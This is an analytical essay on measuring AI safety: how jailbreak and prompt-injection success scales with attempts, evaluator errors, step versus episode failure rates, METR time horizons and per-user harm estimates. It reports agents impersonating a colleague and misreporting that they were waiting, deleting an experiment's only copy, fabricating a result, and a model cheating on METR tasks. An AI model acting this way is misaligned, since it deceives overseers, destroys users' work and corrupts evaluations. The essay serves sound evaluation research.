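Predicting attack success at 100,000 attempts per item from a test with 1,000 requires estimating how many items have very low success rates, and the test measures those items worst. If an item's success rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 attempts will fail, making it look the same as an item on which the attack can never succeed. By 100,000 attempts, the attack will almost certainly have succeeded on the first item, but it will still have failed on the second. If every attempt in the test failed on a tenth of the items, the test alone can't show whether success would eventually approach 100% or stay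 at 90%.

Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a smooth distribution to the items' single-attempt success rates, including the number of items with no successes, and using it to simulate more attempts. On artificial data with a known power law, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the average curve. It therefore makes better use of a limited number of attempts. But because the power law was built into the data, this test can't show that a real system's rarest successes follow the same distribution as its more common ones.

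They also suggest that the pattern may come partly from the tests. Benchmark designers choose items with a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to report a striking regularity than its absence. An exponent measured on 159 chosen requests may therefore not apply to the requests that misusers make.

### Attempt budgets and evaluator errors

Comparisons of attacks often mix the strength of an attack with the number of attempts it gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the rewriting attack beat another attack, DeepInception, by 64% to 32% on the model Vicuna-7B. But rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception could generate only one. When both were limited to five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%.

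The limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so it had fewer starting points. DeepInception's result is easier to interpret because the only change was giving it five attempts. If all 50 requests had shared the same 32% success rate, five independent attempts would have given about 85%. The actual rate was 66%, which is consistent with some requests being much harder than others.

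When Llama 2-7B answered 50 harmful requests once each, in their original wording, none of the answers counted as harmful. After 100 attempts at each unchanged request, half of the requests had produced at least one answer that a Qwen3 evaluator scored as harmful. With the same evaluator, none of the eight attack methods scored above 30% on Llama 2, although they had far fewer attempts. A fair test of an attack therefore needs a baseline in which the unchanged request gets as many attempts as the attack.

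The success rate over the 100 attempts was even higher under the other two evaluators, at 80% with a trained classifier and 100% with a check for refusal phrases. The 100% means only that every request had at least one answer without a listed phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent.

An evaluator's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as real failures do. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, a perfectly safe system will appear to fail on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts and about 63% after 100. System A in the earlier example had the same results. A tester who looked only at the totals could not distinguish a system that fails 1% of the time from a perfectly safe one with a slightly unreliable evaluator.

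The Llama 2 result could also come from evaluator errors. If every attempt had about a 0.7% chance of success, about 50% of requests would have at least one recorded success after 100 attempts. The same would happen if no attempt succeeded but the evaluator wrongly marked 0.7% of them as successes. A manual reviewer found real successes on roughly 42% of the requests and largely agreed with the Qwen3 evaluator about which ones. This is evidence that most of the recorded successes were real, though the reviewer relied on subjective judgement without formal criteria.

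The distortion is greatest when real failures are rare. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the evaluator flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. The evaluator then flags 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9%, or about 1.1% of all answers. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one flagged answer is about 67%, while the chance of at least one harmful answer is 9.5%.

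Unequal budgets make this worse, because an attack with more attempts also gets more false positives. With a 1% false positive rate per attempt, an attack that never works scores 22% if it has 25 attempts and 1% if it has one. Errors can also change which answers an attack produces. If it stops as soon as its own evaluator marks an answer as a success, a false positive can end the search before it finds a real success.

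Checking the flagged answers a second time would remove most of the false positives. With 50 requests and 100 attempts at each, a 1% false positive rate produces about 50 false alarms among 5,000 answers, few enough for people to read. If a second automated evaluator also misjudged 1% of harmless answers, independently of the first, the false positive rate would drop to 0.01% per answer, or about a 1% chance of at least one false positive in 100 attempts at a request. But both evaluators might well misjudge the same incoherent answer.

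When a system must succeed on all k attempts, an evaluator that wrongly rejects correct answers can make it look less reliable than it is. If the evaluator rejects 1% of correct answers, a perfect agent scores about 90% at ten attempts and 37% at a hundred. A company testing for reliability should therefore check how often its evaluator rejects correct answers, while one testing resistance to attack should check how often it flags harmless answers.

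### Published results at one and many attempts

Anthropic reports results for several numbers of attempts in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document on safety and abilities that accompanies the model. The tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For one of them, the security firm Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios and estimated the chance of finding at least one that works:

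| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The three models rank in the same order at every number of attempts, so a buyer comparing them would choose the same one from any column. But a company that accepted a rate of up to 2% would approve all three based on one attempt, and only Fable 5.1 based on ten.

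Extrapolating from a single attempt can be misleading, as results for an earlier model show. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had the same 4.7% rate and attempts were independent, the figures would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual figures were probably lower because some scenarios were much more resistant than others, although similar attempts could have had a similar effect.

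The September system card also has tests in which an attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. These report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Some results come with an added safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it:

| Test and model | Safeguard | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
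| Coding, Fable 5.1 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | Off | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | On | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Fable 5 | Off | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 without thinking | Off | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |

The coding rows use the stronger of two attackers. With Fable 5.1, the safeguard cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters but protected only two more scenarios. With Opus 5, it cut them by four-fifths but protected no additional scenarios. The safeguard makes a large difference against an attacker who gets only one or two attempts, but almost none against one who can make 200 undetected. Anthropic considers the test very permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system and each repeated attempt raises their chance of being caught. A test at perhaps five or ten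 attempts would be more informative about a monitored product than either column.

In the computer-use tests, the order of the models reverses depending on whether we count successful attacks or scenarios with at least one success. Opus 5 without thinking (without written reasoning before it acts) had about 100 successful attacks against it across four scenarios, while Fable 5 had about 70 across six. With only 14 scenarios, a difference of two could easily be chance, so the results illustrate how the unit can change a ranking but are poor evidence about which model is safer against a persistent attacker.

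The rates also depend on the attacker. On the same 40 coding scenarios, without the safeguard, an older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, Opus 5 was the more vulnerable of the two. The unit of analysis stayed the same, so it can't explain the reversal. Part of the explanation may be that a filter redirected many of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 to another model, Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, so its rates describe the whole system rather than the model alone.

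The effect of allowing more attempts depends on how the attacker makes them. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that near-copies of one attack, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier failures produce different curves of success rate against number of attempts. It recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. The best number to use for a headline figure still depends on how many attempts the deployed system would allow.

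The setting can affect the success rate as much as the number of attempts does. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If they were calculated from 14 scenarios, one more successful scenario would add about seven percentage points, so the figures are less precise than they look.

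Other developers publish less about repeated attempts. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic's included results for several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts.

OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for hidden instructions of 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If attempts at each scenario were independent, the share of scenarios in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against Sol could be from 3.8% to 98%, depending on how the successes were spread across scenarios. The ranges for Terra and Luna are nearly as wide, so the averages don't show which version would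 best resist a persistent attacker. If OpenAI published the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, readers could use the standard estimator to calculate the rate for any number of attempts up to the number made.

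## One step or a whole episode

An agent attempts an assignment in a sequence of steps, so testers can report how often a step goes wrong or how often a whole episode does. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake is just under 50%. This calculation treats every step as equally risky, assumes that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and ignores the possibility of repair.

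Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines keep running, allows the risk to change over time. Its central quantity is the hazard, h(t), the chance of a first failure at step t given that there was none before. The chance of getting through T steps without a failure is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach to study when agents first make a move that ends the episode. It gives each step, up to a maximum of 20, its own baseline risk.

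How the hazard changes during an episode matters most when testers extrapolate to longer episodes. Suppose one agent has a hazard of 1% at every step, and another has a hazard of 4% for the first 20 steps, while it works out what the assignment requires, and 0.25% after that. Over 100 steps, both hazards average 1%, and both agents complete about 37% of episodes without a failure. Over 200 steps, the first agent completes 13% without a failure and the second completes 28%.

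### Mistakes that an agent can undo

A hazard describes only the first failure, but an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. A simple model with two states allows for this. An episode is clean until the agent slips, then contaminated until the agent repairs the damage. Let a be the chance of a slip at each clean step, and r the chance of recovery at each contaminated one. An episode that starts clean is also clean after t steps with probability

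r ÷ (a + r) + a ÷ (a + r) × (1 − a − r)^t

Without recovery, r is 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − a)^t, the baseline for independent steps. With recovery, the second term shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, and the probability settles at r ÷ (a + r).

Suppose agent A slips at 1% of clean steps and never recovers. Agent B slips at 3% of clean steps but has a 50% chance of recovering at each later step. Over 100 steps, the model gives these results:

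| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips per clean step | 1% | 3% | A |
| Average share of steps spent contaminated | 37% | 6% | B |
| Episodes that end clean | 37% | 94% | B |
| Episodes with at least one slip | 63% | 95% | A |

A makes mistakes less often, but B is far more likely to finish with everything in order. This reversal occurs only in episodes of six or more steps. In shorter episodes, A is also more likely to finish with everything in order, so a test with short assignments would favour the wrong agent for long ones.

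The table also shows that moving from steps to episodes doesn't settle the ranking. If a slip can't be undone, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger, later recovery is worthless. The measure that matters is then whether an episode contains any slip, and A is again safer. The ranking by steps also depends on what the grader counts. A grader who marks only new slips will prefer A, while one who marks every step taken in a contaminated state will prefer B.

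In most work, only some slips are irreversible. Suppose one in a hundred is. A averages about 0.6 slips per episode and B about 2.8, so B causes roughly 2.2 more irreversible slips per hundred episodes. But about 58 more episodes per hundred end contaminated with A than with B. A is the better choice only if an irreversible slip does more than about 26 times as much damage as a contaminated ending. If one slip in ten is irreversible, the break-even point falls to about 2.6 times.

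### Whether one mistake leads to the next

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and bioinformatics. They had a label for every step in the first two fields. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

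In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One mistake may cause the next, as when an agent edits the wrong file and then builds on the edit.

But pooling easy and hard runs can produce a similar jump with no dependence between steps. Suppose 90% of runs are easy, with 1% of steps wrong, and 10% are hard, with 40% wrong. Among 1,000 steps in those proportions, 9 of the 900 easy steps and 40 of the 100 hard steps are wrong, for a total of 49 mistakes. About 16 of the 49 steps that follow a mistake are also wrong, or 33%. Of the 951 steps that follow a correct step, about 33 are wrong, or 3.5%. The error rate is more than nine times higher after a mistake only because a step that follows a mistake is more likely to be in a hard run.

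The 3.0% and 40.4% figures pool runs by different models on different tasks, so they can't show how much of the jump is caused by an earlier mistake. Earlier mistakes probably do cause some of it. Rahman and colleagues had two language models read the runs and classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The two models' classifications agreed fairly well, though both models may have labelled too many mistakes as consequences. A more convincing test would copy a run partway through, insert a mistake into one copy and let the agent continue both.

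The explanation affects what a developer should do. If hard assignments account for most of the jump, the developer should try to recognise them beforehand and give them to a person. If early mistakes cause later ones, it is better to check the agent's work early and restart it from the last good step.

These figures also don't give the recovery rate r. In software engineering, about 60% of steps after a mistake were correct, but a step can be sensible in itself and still rely on the earlier error. Rahman and colleagues therefore counted a run as recovered only if the agent went on to solve the task, which happened in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake.

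Recovery differed greatly between fields. Software engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat the contrast as tentative because the samples were small. If it holds, r depends heavily on feedback from the environment, and an agent that looks like B in a well-tested codebase may look like A elsewhere.

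### Long chains and the independence prediction

When mistakes cluster, more episodes contain none. In the mixture of easy and hard runs above, 4.9% of all steps are wrong. If mistakes were independent, 37% of 20-step episodes would contain none. The actual share is 74%, because about four in five mistakes fall in the hard runs, which make up only a tenth of all runs.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about this size. It tested agents on simulated web services, with subtasks such as renewing expired credentials and repairing rejected requests, given either singly or in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%.

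Across all 19 models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. These figures exclude two simulated services on which no model passed a 20-part chain. Wan and colleagues calculated the prediction separately for each model and service, so differences between models or between services can't explain the gap.

The grading is part of the explanation. A chain passes if the final subtask's answer and end state are right, along with any earlier results that the grader treats as essential to later ones, so the agent doesn't have to complete every earlier subtask in full. On the services that at least one model could pass, successful runs of 20-part chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. Six independent subtasks, each with a 94.9% pass rate, would give an overall pass rate of about 72.7%. The formula may therefore have failed partly because 20 was the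 wrong number of subtasks to use.

Wan and colleagues also think that competence is correlated within a run, so a model that copes with a service early tends to cope later. They don't estimate how much each explanation contributes. Grading all 20 subtasks within each chain would help separate the explanations.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short tasks, the expected success rate would be 0.758^4, or 33%. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents persisting in an error once they have made it.

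That explanation is incomplete, because nothing that happens after the first failure can lower the chance of finishing without one. Success can fall below the prediction only if the parts of a long task are harder than the same amount of work in a short one, even for an agent that has not yet failed. This could happen if work on a short task can pass with a hidden flaw that would cause problems later in a long one, or if long tasks are harder from the start.

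*Beyond pass@1* has some evidence for the second possibility. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's episodes that ended before the model completed any subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Qwen3's shortfall may not be typical, though. Ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% predicted by raising 76.3% to the fourth power. Making a separate prediction for each model and averaging them would give a somewhat higher figure than 34%.

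Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether the same steps become harder in a longer task. Two open models worked on short and long versions of artificial tasks, with twice as many steps in the long version, and Zhao compared their accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the long version. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop, so the amount of material to read may matter more than the number of steps to take.

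These results are evidence against using either the independence formula or a fixed correction to it. Clustered mistakes and lenient grading raise success on long tasks above the formula's prediction, while harder opening steps reduce success. A developer who needs the success rate for 100-step episodes should measure it by running some episodes of that length.

### Harms that only one unit reveals

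Some harms come from a combination of steps that are each acceptable. Suppose an agent is allowed to make payments of up to $500 without approval, and it sends the same supplier 20 payments of $450. A grader who looks at one payment at a time will pass all 20, but over the whole episode the agent has sent $9,000 without anyone's approval.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A permissions check would have caught the renaming. But waiting for a reply is a reasonable step, and only someone looking at the whole episode could see that no reply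 would come.

A grader that looks only at the outcome misses other faults. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the run counted as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another solved run, an agent made up a result instead of calculating it.

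The safety audit found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. These actions occurred in at most 2.6% of the 2,518 runs, and the two models that judged the actions often disagreed about what was unsafe. The audit is better evidence that a passing result can hide serious harm than of how often this happens.

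The final step is a poor guide to whether an episode succeeded. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software engineering and computer use runs. An episode in *APIFlow-Bench* can fail even when every step does its job. On the services that models could pass, 77% of failed 20-part chains left the simulated service in the correct final state but gave the user a wrong or incomplete answer. Two services produced nearly all of these failures, so the percentage may reflect those services more than agents in general.

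*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are responding by grading individual steps. These step-level grades can be unreliable. The best of six leading models found the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but Claude Opus 4.6 still detected no mistake in about two-thirds of the failed software engineering runs.

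False alarms also accumulate over steps, as they do over repeated attempts. Runs in computer use average 33 steps. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in 28% of perfect runs of that length.

Step labels can be useful even when they aren't reliable enough to serve as a safety record. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on them and used it to choose among an agent's candidate runs. This raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, from 81.8% to 90.2%.

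It makes sense for a safety test to measure both episodes and steps. Testers can grade the outcome of every episode and separately record whether any step was irreversible or outside the agent's permissions. They then don't need to grade every harmless step, and they still record a deleted database when the episode ends well.

### Task length and time horizons

A rate per step also depends on how many steps the agent chooses to take. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the minimum number of actions a task requires from the number an agent takes. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 requires eight actions. An agent that makes one mistake in those eight has a failure rate of 12.5% per step. If it makes the same mistake but also takes 42 unnecessary, harmless actions, its rate falls to 2%.

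Time horizons avoid this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The unit is still the episode, since each run passes or fails as a whole, and the curve shows how the pass rate changes with task length.

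*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and doesn't take the exact figure literally.

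Stronger models have since appeared, but the original tasks are too short to measure them well. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on work that required judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

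The required success rate changes the horizon a great deal, even when the unit of analysis stays the same. Metavert lists Opus 4.6's horizon as about 70 minutes at 80% success and 12 hours at 50%. A manager would therefore delegate a four-hour task if a 50% chance of success were enough, but not if the task required 80%.

The way runs are scored can change the result even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

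Researchers have also used these curves to infer how risk changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents have a constant hazard, or chance of failing, for each minute the task would take a human. The success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, far more than the estimated 70 minutes. Ord later concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

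Zhao shows that the curve can't support that conclusion, because of the same pooling problem that affects consecutive mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant within each type. Overall success is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 62% at 20 minutes, 52% at 40 and 47% at 80. The curve flattens because, as tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones but still passes most of the easy ones.

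Repeated runs can help distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of hard and easy tasks. In this example, two runs of the same 40-minute task both succeed 48% of the time, as often as one run of an 80-minute task succeeds. The two rates are equal when the hazard is constant within each task. If the hazard fell during each task, the single long run would succeed more often than the pair, and if it rose, less often. The comparison assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed.

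METR's data show large differences in success rate between tasks of similar length. Its GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A 50% success rate at this length is therefore an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. A user who gives the agent the same kind of task every day might see it succeed every time or never.

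Zhao also cites an anonymous 2026 paper that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and found that the hazard rises during a task. This doesn't settle the question either, because the same calculation can show a rising hazard when the risk within each task is flat, if long tasks have harder opening steps than short ones, as they do in Zhao's experiments. Only tests that score the same steps at different task lengths can distinguish a rising risk from a flat one.

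Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend is therefore more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model.

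What a horizon means also depends on what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could solve them in parallel. By that standard, some of the 20-part chains in *APIFlow-Bench* may be closer to a few short tasks than to a single long one.

METR's reviewers check for cheating before they count a run as a success, but a time horizon measures only whether agents complete their tasks. The agent that deleted an experiment to free disk space would get full credit for the project it built.

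## From a rate in testing to a number of people or incidents

A failure rate per episode is not enough to estimate how many people a deployed product's failures will affect. That number also depends on how much people use the product and on whether the failures reach many users once each or a few users repeatedly.

### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

A rate per conversation counts a conversation once, however many of its messages contain a problem. A rate per user counts a person once, however many such conversations that person has. It also needs a period, because more people will have had at least one problem in a year than in a week. For any one period,

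share of users affected = share of messages affected × messages per user ÷ affected messages per affected user

Suppose a million people each send 100 messages in a week, and 10,000 of those 100 million messages show signs of a personal crisis. The rate per message is 0.01%. If each of the 10,000 messages comes from a different person, 1% of users are affected. If they all come from 100 people who each sent 100 of them, 0.01% of users are affected. A helpline contacting each person would need to make 10,000 calls in the first case and 100 in the second.

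The number of messages per user also changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If messages per user double while the share of affected messages stays the same, the share of affected users can double too, even though the model behaves no worse.

Some studies cannot give a rate per user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with AI assistants, that rate would give about 76,000 such conversations a day. But privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so the 76,000 could involve nearly as many people or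 far fewer. The difference matters because the researchers expect repeated episodes to compound for the same person.

### OpenAI's figures in both units

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per user and per message. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, which allows a conversion into people:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 800 million users |
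|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. By the formula above, if the average user sent 28 messages a week, affected users sent an average of four messages with such signs. Because of rounding, the published 0.01% of messages could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so that average could be from about two to six.

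The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the two figures use different criteria as well as different units. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. On these figures, the number reaches two million only if no more than 400,000 people showed both signs.

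If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, and nobody corrected for it, 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Any cases the detector missed would raise the true figure.

Converting the weekly figures into yearly ones requires knowing how often the same people reappear. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, and 1.2 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. If those 1.2 million are always the same people, the yearly total is also 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, the total is about 62 million.

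OpenAI's later publications don't update these shares. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Readers can't convert that into a number of people without the starting rate and the number of real conversations like these. The publication does give a reason to measure more than single messages, since some requests look harmless until they are read alongside an earlier message or conversation.

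OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), teenagers used ChatGPT for an average of less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. These figures measure use, and a long session isn't by itself a sign of distress. But they show why an average describes the heaviest users poorly.

### What a test with no failures shows

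Suppose testers run 1,000 episodes and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and episodes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The upper limit on the failure rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is therefore about 0.3%. More generally, the upper limit after n episodes with no failures is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

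Over 10 million episodes in deployment, a rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures. The test results are consistent with both 30,000 failures and none, so 30,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

One failure in the 1,000 episodes would have raised the upper limit from 0.30% to 0.47%, or from 30,000 failures to 47,000. A developer who treats no failures as a pass and one failure as an alarm is reacting to a small difference in evidence, unless the failure itself reveals something new.

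Ruling out more than 100 failures in 10 million deployment episodes would take about 300,000 test episodes with no failures, and ruling out an average of more than one would take 30 million, three times as many as in the deployment. These figures hold only if the test episodes resemble those in deployment. Related episodes, such as many variations on one scenario, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

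The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that never works in a test. Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, set up more than ten teenage accounts to see whether ChatGPT would alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. 凤凰网 reported that none of the accounts produced a timely alert. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with alerts arriving on time in up to 26% of cases. OpenAI objected that most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls took effect, which can take hours. Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some accounts for long enough. In that case, only those accounts are good evidence of how the working feature performs, and because there are fewer of them, the upper limit is higher than 26%.

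### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by estimating how likely each one is to produce the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and one that gets it once in a billion will usually both look safe in a single try, but the first is much more likely to produce a harmful answer in deployment.

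They estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same request. A cheaper method is to read off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests rises. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d × log n

where c and d are constants. In other words, every tenfold increase in requests divides −log Q by the same factor. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives grounds for expecting this pattern under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

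Suppose that factor is 2 and the riskiest of 100 requests has about a 1 in 9 million chance of producing a harmful answer. The riskiest of 1,000 then has a chance of about 1 in 3,000, the riskiest of 10,000 about 1.8%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13.5%. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly find no harmful answers, but under this forecast a deployment with 100,000 requests should include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in seven.

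To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened on much larger numbers. The alternative was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests instead of concentrating on the highest. This table converts the average errors, which the paper gives in powers of ten, into factors:

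| Quantity forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test requests) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The average error was 50-fold, but the errors varied widely. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that percentage and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In most of those misses, the forecast and the actual probability were probably both tiny, because the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The forecasts are better suited to a safety test than the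 simpler method because they err towards false alarms.

Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one.

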